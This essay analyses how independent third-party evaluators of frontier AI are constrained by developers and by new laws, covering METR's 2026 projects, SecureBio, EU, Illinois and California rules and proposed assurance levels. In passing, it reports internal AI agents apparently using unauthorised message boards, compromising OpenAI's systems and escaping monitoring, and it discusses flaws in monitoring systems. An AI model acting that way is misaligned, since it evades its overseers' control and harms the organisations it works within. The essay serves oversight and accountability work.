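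To meet the clause on transparent methods and results, SecureBio reports the tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, and the model's scores. It also reports which versions it tested, how long it had to test them, and how any limits on access or resources probably affected its judgement of the risk.

SecureBio withholds sensitive information, meaning material that could help someone cause harm or that is protected intellectual property, and it states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. To decide what is hazardous, it uses an existing set of biology requests that models should refuse, consults academics, civil society and governments, or does both. The developer therefore can't suppress a finding just by calling it dangerous. Outsiders have more difficulty judging what is protected intellectual property, because the developer knows best what its rivals have already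 worked out.

Under its own rules, SecureBio also publishes its report or a statement alongside the developer's, so that readers can see the findings in context, and it issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind. It keeps some test questions private and compares the model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. A large gap could mean the model has seen some of the other questions before, which was the worry when OpenAI held most of the answers to FrontierMath.

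Some of these rules conflict. SecureBio reports only overall scores so that developers can't train their models to pass particular tasks, but this also stops outsiders from checking how it marked those tasks. It also promises its own report only "where public disclosure is appropriate", which lets SecureBio decide when that is. It could close this gap by announcing every assessment it starts, even if it publishes nothing else about some of them.

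AEF-1 binds only the evaluators that adopt it, so a developer that finds its terms too demanding can look for an evaluator that has not adopted it.

### The developers' case for control

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the developers' side. The Forum's members want assessments to be "fit-for-purpose" and bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The right time and depth depend on the model, its intended use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications.

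Some of this is just good planning. For example, a review of a test's design is most useful before the developer has finished the test. But the developer also decides what counts as a meaningful signal, and this approach includes no procedure for when the assessor disagrees.

The association describes three jobs for an outside assessor, with very different amounts of freedom: checking the developer's own tests, applying the assessor's own methods, or supplying expertise and staff that the developer lacks. An assessor who reviews a test's design without rerunning the test can't catch mistakes in how the developer ran it. One who builds a specialised test for the developer may not be checking the developer's safety claims. A system card that credits an outside organisation could be describing any of these jobs, so readers need to know which one.

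Confidentiality is the developers' stronger argument. To repeat a test properly, an assessor may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum warns that providing these can expose a company's intellectual property or require technical systems that the company can't share securely. Evaluators are also targets for theft. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive, but a developer might reasonably hesitate to send it secret code.

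These are good reasons to control where an evaluator works and what she takes home, but much weaker reasons to control what she examines. A developer that fears a leak can give her a company laptop that never leaves the building and still let her choose which questions to investigate.

### Four sets of terms

METR worked on four projects in 2026 that involved developers' internal AI agents, each on different terms. The broadest, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), studied whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The March assessment of Anthropic's monitoring began when an Anthropic employee proposed it. METR carried out the Hugging Face investigation with help from Redwood Research. METR and Redwood also ran a joint pilot to test OpenAI's monitoring, which The Straits Times reported in *External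 evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Under its usual policy, METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used an estimated $400,000 of free credits in six days.

| Project | Time and staff | Access and its limits | Control over the public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Four-week assessment window, four companies | Most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information | METR had the final say, but companies could remove their non-public information or leave silently |
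| Anthropic monitoring | Three weeks, one METR employee | A subset of the monitoring and security systems | METR published an account in March and some further findings in May |
| Hugging Face investigation | Six days on site, two METR employees and one from Redwood | No use of the main model and no direct access to infrastructure data | METR wrote the report, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
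| OpenAI monitoring pilot | Three weeks, one researcher each from METR and Redwood | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under supervision | Broad summary only, with redactions that the evaluators couldn't disclose independently |

Companies in the Frontier Risk Report could withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their non-public information. The report covers four companies, and readers can't tell whether a fifth started and left. Such a withdrawal could seriously distort the results. For example, if five companies monitored 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 30% of their agents' actions, the average would be 72%. If the last company withdrew, the published average would rise to 82.5%, and the report would omit the company with the least monitoring.

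The exit option also gives a company bargaining power if it stays. If METR insisted on including an awkward detail, the company could threaten to leave and withdraw everything else it had shared. METR says it offered the option partly because it needed good working relationships, and that it also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

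Leaving out a poorly supported claim is ordinary caution, provided that METR was equally strict about flattering claims. Avoiding comparisons between companies does readers more harm, because a government deciding which company to inspect first would want to know which one had the weakest controls.

Even so, these terms were better than some of METR's earlier ones, which required it to submit certain reports for the company's approval. This time the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole. They received a nearly final draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response.

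METR opens its reports with a statement on whether a company removed anything important to the conclusions. The Frontier Risk Report states that there were no such removals beyond those noted in the text. METR admits that this was a subjective judgement, and that the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. Readers therefore know that METR considered its conclusions sound, but they have less evidence to check them against.

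### How scope and access changed at OpenAI

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the Hugging Face investigation. Six closely resembled questions that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the agents' test had contributed to their misbehaviour. The question was fair, though the answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

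The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs would be adequate. It covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had said in a public presentation that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. These subjects may matter more for preventing another attack than the agents' exact movements during the first one.

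A narrow investigation has the advantage of speed. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public some basic facts sooner. METR published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. Its report lists the excluded subjects, so a careful reader won't mistake it for an assessment of OpenAI's overall safety.

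METR couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and barred its own researchers from using it too, so the refusal may have had nothing to do with METR. The investigators also had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't search its systems directly. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 records of individual agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A developer that selects evidence this way may miss something, even if it is trying to help.

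The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI then invited the team back twice. For the last visit, after METR had pointed out gaps in a draft, OpenAI supplied a much broader set of 1,196 records, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR says the extra data led it to expand and revise the report significantly. This reflects well on OpenAI, but the quality of the investigation depended on invitations that another developer might not have sent.

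METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. METR also discloses that it changed the report's structure, emphasis or tone after comments from OpenAI, but readers can't see where.

The pilot on OpenAI's monitoring ran from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. The two researchers had deep access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, but the public got only a general account, released on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays CNBC's reporting, METR and Redwood said they hadn't designed the pilot to give the public a full picture of the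 monitoring system.

Some delay was sensible, because publishing a weakness before OpenAI had repaired it could have helped an attacker or a misbehaving agent. But that doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, as they had in some earlier work. The Straits Times reports that the evaluators expect more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

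In the OpenAI pilot, the evaluators saw more of the company's internal systems than they had in the Hugging Face investigation, but they could tell the public less about them. The four projects therefore don't show a steady move towards independence. A developer may be willing to show outsiders more if it keeps control of what they publish. That arrangement is useful for finding flaws but much less useful for holding the developer to account.

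### Promises of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by hosting embedded assessments. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said his company was "unilaterally committing" to an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. According to Charnock and colleagues, the heads of xAI and Microsoft signalled general support but did not make the same commitment.

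Neither promise settled the terms. According to CNBC, Anthropic said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings. Anthropic hired Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. It was also discussing pilots of some "elements" of embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits, which would fund the work themselves. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Goodfire and Apollo Research.

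Charnock and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on much more detailed terms before the work starts. Under their proposal, evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended. The developer would also provide any further information the evaluators requested unless it gave them a specific reason for refusing. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter, and the developer could remove only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information.

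A senior employee responsible for safety would have to review the findings and oversee the company's response. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and how. If a serious problem remained, the evaluators could take it to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matured, they could go to a government body if these internal channels failed.

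These terms would address most of the weaknesses in METR's four projects, but a developer could still refuse to sign them or decline to renew the agreement. The proposal for continuous assessment would help, because it is much easier to notice when a permanent arrangement ends than when a developer doesn't invite an evaluator back.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

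Balesni wrote that former colleagues were confused about what to believe, afraid to speak, and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed employees or to outsiders. He feared that this would lead OpenAI to cut corners on safety. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

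The two accounts may be partly compatible. An employee might send an evaluator information that he considers necessary for a proper assessment but the company considers secret. The statements CNBC quoted don't identify the information involved, so they can't show whether OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule or punishing people for helping evaluators.

The dismissals could make other employees more cautious in either case. An engineer who doesn't know which answers are permitted will probably give short ones. An evaluator with full access to the code may then never learn which part of it the developer's staff distrust. A developer could reduce this risk by telling its staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish them for doing so. Charnock and colleagues include legal protections among the terms the two sides should agree on in advance.

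Private interviews would help too. IAEA reviewers prefer the regulator to leave the room when they interview a licensee, and an engineer at an AI developer may need the same privacy from her manager. This is harder to arrange when the developer insists on accompanying evaluators to protect its secrets, as OpenAI did during the monitoring pilot. The developer could still let an evaluator speak to an employee alone, then check the evaluator's notes for secrets before the evaluator leaves the building.

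### Telling redaction from suppression

A redaction is legitimate if the developer removes only what it must to prevent a specific harm. Suppression means removing a finding because it is embarrassing. A single sentence may be both dangerous and embarrassing. For example, an evaluator might find that a monitoring system misses 30% of agents' actions because of a particular fault. The developer may have good reason to withhold the details of the fault until it is repaired, but it could publish the 30% figure straight away.

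UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a similar distinction as "selective disclosure". An evaluator explains a test's purpose and method but withholds details that could enable misuse or spoil the test, such as dangerous biological data or ways round a model's safeguards. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* starts from maximum transparency, so that readers can judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible.

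Readers can't check the removed text, so they have to judge the process that removed it. For that they need the report to disclose at least the following:

- who chose the questions and the period covered, and which questions the evaluator proposed but the developer rejected
- which models, data and staff the evaluator asked for and didn't get, with the developer's reasons
- how long the work took, who did it, and what the developer provided in money or in kind
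- who could remove text, on what grounds, and roughly how much they removed on each ground
- whether the evaluator thinks the removals affect its conclusions, and whether the contract left it free to say so
- which changes of substance or emphasis the evaluator made at the developer's request
- whether a participant could leave silently, and how many started and finished
- when the developer received the findings, and which serious problems it has not yet fixed

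The Hugging Face report does well on this list. It discloses the scope, the missing access, the free credits and OpenAI's power to redact, though it describes the edits to tone and emphasis only in general terms. The Frontier Risk Report also states its rules openly, but it can't satisfy the item on silent exit without breaking METR's promise to the companies. Next time, METR could keep that promise and still publish how many companies started, without naming the ones that left.

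An evaluator allowed to disclose everything on the list might still disagree with the developer about whether a particular passage was secret. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI and METR negotiated the wording used to describe the redactions, and METR could warn readers in its opening statement if they failed to agree on something important. A reviewer with no stake in future invitations from the developer could instead read the disputed passage and decide whether it was secret. The developer would have to trust that reviewer with its secrets and agree to accept a decision it disliked.

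## Legal tests of independence and checks on the evaluators

Most developers and evaluators still settle their terms by private contract. Lawmakers in Europe and a few American states have begun to set minimum terms, although most of the American rules won't take effect until 2028 or later.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act classes the most capable models as posing systemic risk. Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires developers that sign to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to running their own tests.

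Under the Code, an independent evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. It also needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. The developer chooses the evaluator. The Code doesn't set a share of income at which fees become financial dependence. An evaluator that gets 5% of its budget from the developer would probably qualify and one that gets 60% probably wouldn't, but it is hard to say whether one that gets 25% would.

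The Code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model, a comparison the developer makes itself. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable because the field is small, but a developer could make its search fail by offering terms that no careful evaluator would accept.

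The developer has to justify either exception in the report it sends to the European AI Office. If it did use outside evaluators, it explains why it chose them and includes their reports as far as confidentiality allows. Nobody can fine a developer for breaking the voluntary code, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaking the AI Act itself of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

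### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only American state that requires independent audits of large AI developers. Its law, SB 315, dates from July 2026 and covers frontier-model developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

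The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Unlike financial auditing, AI auditing has hardly any such standards, so the first few audits may do a lot to define them.

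The developer hires and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the two may have no other financial interest in each other, and that the fee can't depend on the results. A strict reading of these rules could cause more trouble for an evaluator that takes free tokens for its own research than for one that only charges a fee.

Much of the audit concerns the developer's own safety framework. The law specifies what the framework must cover, including how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks (Illinois General Assembly), but the developer writes it. An honest auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had followed its framework even if the commitments in it were weak.

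The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million.

### California's two laws

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026 but doesn't require any developer to use an auditor. Under SB 813, an auditor can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to be designated an independent verification organisation (IVO). The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria.

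The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs the agency to consider whether an applicant is free of operational or management dependence on the companies it assesses, but doesn't mention financial dependence there. An IVO may charge reasonable market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, and it must manage any conflicts of interest. Each year, it must report to the agency and the legislature any changes in its funding that are relevant to its independence.

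Companies still have a reason to pay an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could encourage more audits, but a company that expects a lawsuit will want the audit to be favourable.

AB 1405 has stricter rules about personal ties. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Many of the tests that SecureBio and METR run would presumably fall outside this definition. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from:

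- taking on a client if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence
- auditing a system or process that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client
- seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the client while they work on the audit
- assigning someone who had a material role in the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months

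An earlier draft of the law would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the client, but the final version lets them accept a job the day after they finish. The auditor's report must also recommend a remedy for each deficiency where appropriate, and the rule on reviewing one's own work still lets the same auditor judge the next year whether its recommendation worked.

Licensed accountants are exempt from these independence rules if they follow their own profession's independence rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the state accountancy board investigates.

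| Rule | Who selects and pays | Barred ties | Required disclosure | Who gets the report | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Developer selects, payment left open | Financial, operational or management dependence | Choice of evaluator, or reason for having none | AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows | Fines for breaches of the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Financial interests beyond the fee, fees that depend on results | Summary and redacted report | Developer, and the public in redacted form | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
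| California SB 813 | Client, if it wants an assessment | Operational or management dependence, fees that depend on results | IVO's methods and relevant changes in funding | Not specified for single assessments | Suspension or loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Client | Interests likely to impair independence, own work, job talks during the audit | Auditor's procedures, limits of the audit | Client | Removal from the registry, referral to the Attorney General |

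Whether Accenture's embedded assessment of Anthropic counts as independent could depend on the wording of the legal test. Accenture has a separate business relationship promoting Anthropic's tools, which would probably disqualify it in Illinois. Under AB 1405, the question would be whether that relationship could reasonably be expected to impair Accenture's objectivity. Under SB 813, Accenture might only have to show that it was managing the conflict. Under the European Code, it could argue that a firm of its size doesn't depend on any single AI company.

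In all four cases, the company under assessment can still choose its evaluator. Legislators have mostly addressed extra payments and personal ties, but have left companies this choice, which did so much damage in Gujarat.

### The White House accord and federal bills

There is no federal law on the subject. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company could replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes with little risk beyond embarrassment.

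Two federal proposals would go further. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Department of Commerce. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the IVOs and would override some state AI laws. Neither had passed by October, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

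That month Anthropic also offered Congress its own draft bill. Kalkar and colleagues report that, under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who found a serious but less extreme risk could presumably do little more than report it.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She may be right about legislation, but the audits themselves will take longer.

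### Who checks the evaluators

Registration is the weakest check. Under California's AB 1405, the public will learn who an auditor is, which standards it applies and how it justifies claims about its methods. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. But the agency doesn't test applicants before it registers them. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of the bill as premature, warning that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The objection is a good one, even though businesses have an interest in avoiding audits. A registration number in an advertisement looks like an endorsement, although the agency must publish a statement that it isn't one.

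Accreditation means that another body judges an organisation's competence. The designation proposed in SB 813 is similar but doesn't exist yet. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 for a pilot with up to five approved independent verification organisations (IVOs). Brundage and colleagues propose a national programme with several tiers and a separate endorsement for each speciality, which would help because a good biology tester may know little about computer security.

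A licence is stricter if nobody may do the work without one. The FRONTIER AI Act would require licences for its mandatory assessments, while the licence in an Ohio bill from December 2025 is voluntary.

None of these checks shows whether a particular audit was good, which requires inspecting the finished work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest financial audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years, and publishes part of each report. Many smaller accounting firms also have another firm review their work every three years. AI evaluators have no regular system of either kind, and none of the laws in the table creates one. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with standards approved by the government and the power to withdraw accreditation.

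Kalkar and colleagues describe how an oversight body could inspect randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each evaluation, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. If the evidence didn't support a conclusion, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis or the tests at its own expense. The random checks resemble those in Gujarat, but an inspector who only reads the file would find it harder to catch a false measurement than one who repeats it.

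### How much confidence an audit deserves

Two independent audits can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Independence rules | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal information | Ordinary conflict disclosures | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
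| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Key systems in more depth, internal records, staff interviews | Cooling-off periods, varied income, published terms | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, and authority to examine anything | Payment from someone other than the developer | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
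| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Several independently selected teams | Completely new ways to cheat |

The levels are meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but readers apply the finding to the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly report that a public chatbot is well protected while the developer's staff use a less restricted version that can access the company's internal code. At AAL-1, the auditor may never hear about the internal version. At AAL-3, the developer would have to show how it used its computing power, so a large training run would be hard to hide.

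Brundage and colleagues treat AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 would be very difficult today and AAL-4 isn't yet feasible.

Some recent work doesn't fit neatly into the scheme. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra, less than the few weeks typical of AAL-1. METR had three weeks with Anthropic's monitoring, much less than AAL-2 requires, but it saw internal systems that an ordinary AAL-1 audit would not include.

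The independence rules are weakest at AAL-1, where the auditor relies most on what the company says. A reader of an AAL-1 audit therefore gets less evidence and has less reason to trust the auditor's judgment of it. Brundage and colleagues presumably set weaker rules there to avoid driving new evaluators away. But a ban on fees that depend on the results places almost no burden on evaluators and could easily apply at every level.

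### When the evidence is missing

An evaluator that can't get the information it needs may be tempted to report only on what it saw. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence" should be a valid evaluation result, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information.

Suppose an evaluator wants to check ten safety controls. Six work, one fails, and the developer won't provide the records for the other three. If the report counts only the controls it tested, the pass rate is:

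6 ÷ 7 = 86%

If the missing three would all have failed, the true rate is:

6 ÷ 10 = 60%

Withholding the records has raised the developer's score by 26 percentage points. Under the proposal, the report would instead list six passes, one failure and three controls that the evaluator couldn't assess, with the reasons.

To make this work, the evaluator would write a plan before testing that sets out the question, methods and evidence it needs. A developer that refused a request would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make the final decision. Without a plan, a developer could claim that the evaluator asked for the missing records only after seeing results it disliked.

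AB 1405 already requires the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in evidence or access, but the report goes to the client, which already knows what it withheld. A finding of "insufficient evidence" also matters only if a regulator, insurer or customer treats it as less than a pass. An evaluator that wants to keep a client may prefer a verdict of "insufficient evidence" to one of "unsafe". An oversight body could look for this by checking whether the evaluator pressed for the missing records.

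Kalkar and colleagues would also have each finding apply only to the version and the use that the evaluator tested, and would bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they assess. They propose a fund much like the AI Assessment Fund, except that companies would have to pay into it. Its administrator would assign evaluators and pay them as they finished agreed stages of the work. An evaluator could earn no more for finding faults than for finding none. A company could object to its evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but couldn't choose the replacement.

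This is the most complete answer to conflicts of interest in AI evaluation, but it requires several institutions that don't exist. Two of the four also work for Humane Intelligence, a company in the evaluation business. They want verification to cover businesses that use AI as well as developers. Their argument that ordinary harms deserve attention is sound, but covering those businesses would also enlarge the market for evaluators.

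### Too few evaluators

Strict rules could disqualify many of the people who know how to do this work. A rough calculation with invented figures shows how many a mandatory system might need. Suppose six developers each need two assessments a year, and each assessment takes eight people three months:

6 × 2 × 8 × 3 = 288 months of work, or 24 full-time specialists

Separate teams for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks would bring the total to 72. That seems achievable by 2028, but probably not if every former employee of a developer is excluded.

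The shortage also involves equipment and access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by national AI safety institutes as case studies. In these cases, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing, data, funding or model access it relied on never achieved more than partial independence. In one joint test, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves. The cases are few and mostly unlike audits of large developers, but they suggest that an evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a developer could still lack the means to reach its own conclusions.

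Most of the proposed remedies start small. Kalkar and colleagues would introduce requirements gradually and approve organisations for particular kinds of work. Small organisations could form consortia, with one member accountable for the result. Part of the fund would pay for training and new entrants. The fund could also buy computing power, so that evaluators would depend less on free credits from developers. The European Code instead lets a developer go ahead if it searches for an evaluator and fails to find one, which avoids delays but does not increase the supply of evaluators.

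### Competition to be lenient

More evaluators could make another problem worse, because if several have the same licence, a developer can hire the most lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues point to the American credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Official recognition made the agencies' ratings more valuable but not more accurate, and a bank that couldn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

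The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act could add to this risk, because it would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Some protection is sensible, since few small organisations could survive a lawsuit from a large developer. But if careless evaluators are unlikely to be sued by the people their reports mislead, they have less reason to refuse a client who wants a quick pass.

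The best remedy is to take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, as the compulsory fund would. Kalkar and colleagues would have the administrator reject technically weak bids before comparing prices, and give weight to the quality of an evaluator's past work. Assessing past work relies on inspectors who can recognise leniency, which is difficult when the disputed finding is a matter of judgement. Rotation would help even if they can't, because no evaluator could count on getting the same developer next time.

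### Capture of the overseer

An overseer can also come to serve the industry it is supposed to police. California's SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups on its standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers have knowledge the agency needs, but they also have an interest in standards that their employers can easily meet. Competition between the companies won't help much if all the engineers prefer a short audit.

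Both groups of researchers use the PCAOB as a model, but it has had serious trouble with staff leaving for an accounting firm it inspects. Some moved to KPMG, which obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff altered some of their past work before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency that oversees the PCAOB. An AI overseer would recruit from a much smaller pool, so it would need rules from the start on where its staff can work after they leave.

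Capture can also be ideological or political. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and similar ideas about which AI risks matter. They suggest that the overseer might need protection from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary limits, perhaps as a non-profit outside government. That would make it harder for a president to remove an awkward director, but easier for the field to govern itself.

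Their main safeguard is to divide the work. Lawmakers would decide which systems need evaluation, a separate body would set the standards, and the overseer would approve evaluators but not carry out evaluations itself. A public authority would approve the fund's budget, and independent accountants would audit the fund every year. The accountants could tell whether the money was spent properly, but not whether the overseer had become too lenient with the evaluators. Foreign counterparts could review the overseer's decisions, as IRRS teams do for nuclear regulators, once other countries have their own overseers.

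## Where the nuclear and AI settings differ

Some AI evaluators advise a public authority, as a nuclear TSO does. In Europe their main client is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Britain and the United States have government institutes that test models themselves. Comparing these evaluators and institutes with a TSO shows which differences would remain even if every AI evaluator worked for a government.

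### The AI Office's contractors

In 2025 the AI Office sought contractors for €9.08 million of technical work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. It divided the work into six lots. Five deal with particular risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, wider harms to society, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The sixth covers software and cloud infrastructure for testing AI agents.

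In its procurement notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the European Commission asks contractors not only to carry out testing but also to run workshops that produce risk scenarios and thresholds, build tests for the Commission's private use, and write a standard procedure for assessing risk. A TSO usually checks a licensee's figures against existing limits, whereas the AI Office's contractors help to set the limits. A contractor with ties to a developer could therefore do more harm than an evaluator that softened a single test, because a threshold that was slightly too generous would apply to every model.

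A group led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, won the CBRN lot. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and three other organisations as subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. SecureBio had already won a similar contract from the US government, and it also tests models for OpenAI. According to the IAEA's advice, a TSO that provides similar services to both a regulator and a licensee has a high risk of a conflict of interest.

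The Commission's notice contains no terms on conflicts of interest. The European Commission's *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095*, which the same department issued for an unrelated contract to build two chatbots, required bidders to declare that they had no conflict of interest or "professional conflicting interest". The department presumably asked the safety bidders for something similar, and EU procurement rules let it reject a bidder whose other interests could harm its work on the contract. But a general form may not make clear whether free tokens or early access to a model count as an interest.

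The small budget makes such ties more likely. FAR.AI's contract lasts three years. If the others last as long, the Commission will spend about €3 million a year on all six lots, half of what the Czech nuclear regulator planned to give its two public institutes in 2023. Few contractors could retain a specialist team on their share alone, so most would need other income, and developers are an obvious source.

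### The scientific panel

The AI Office also has a panel of individual experts, mostly academics, who advise it on testing methods and can alert it to serious risks. The Commission appointed 60 of them in June 2026 for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The panel's rules are fairly strict. The regulation that created it, the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), bars members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one, if this could affect their independence (Article 10). By comparison, the French nuclear regulator's standing groups of experts include employees of licensees.

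Members must also declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them. In its call for candidates, the European Commission (2025) extended this to the circumstances of close family members and required experts to update their declarations whenever something changed. The Commission publishes the declarations of the experts it selects, so a journalist could compare them with the funding acknowledged in the experts' papers. A nuclear TSO normally makes its declaration only to the regulator.

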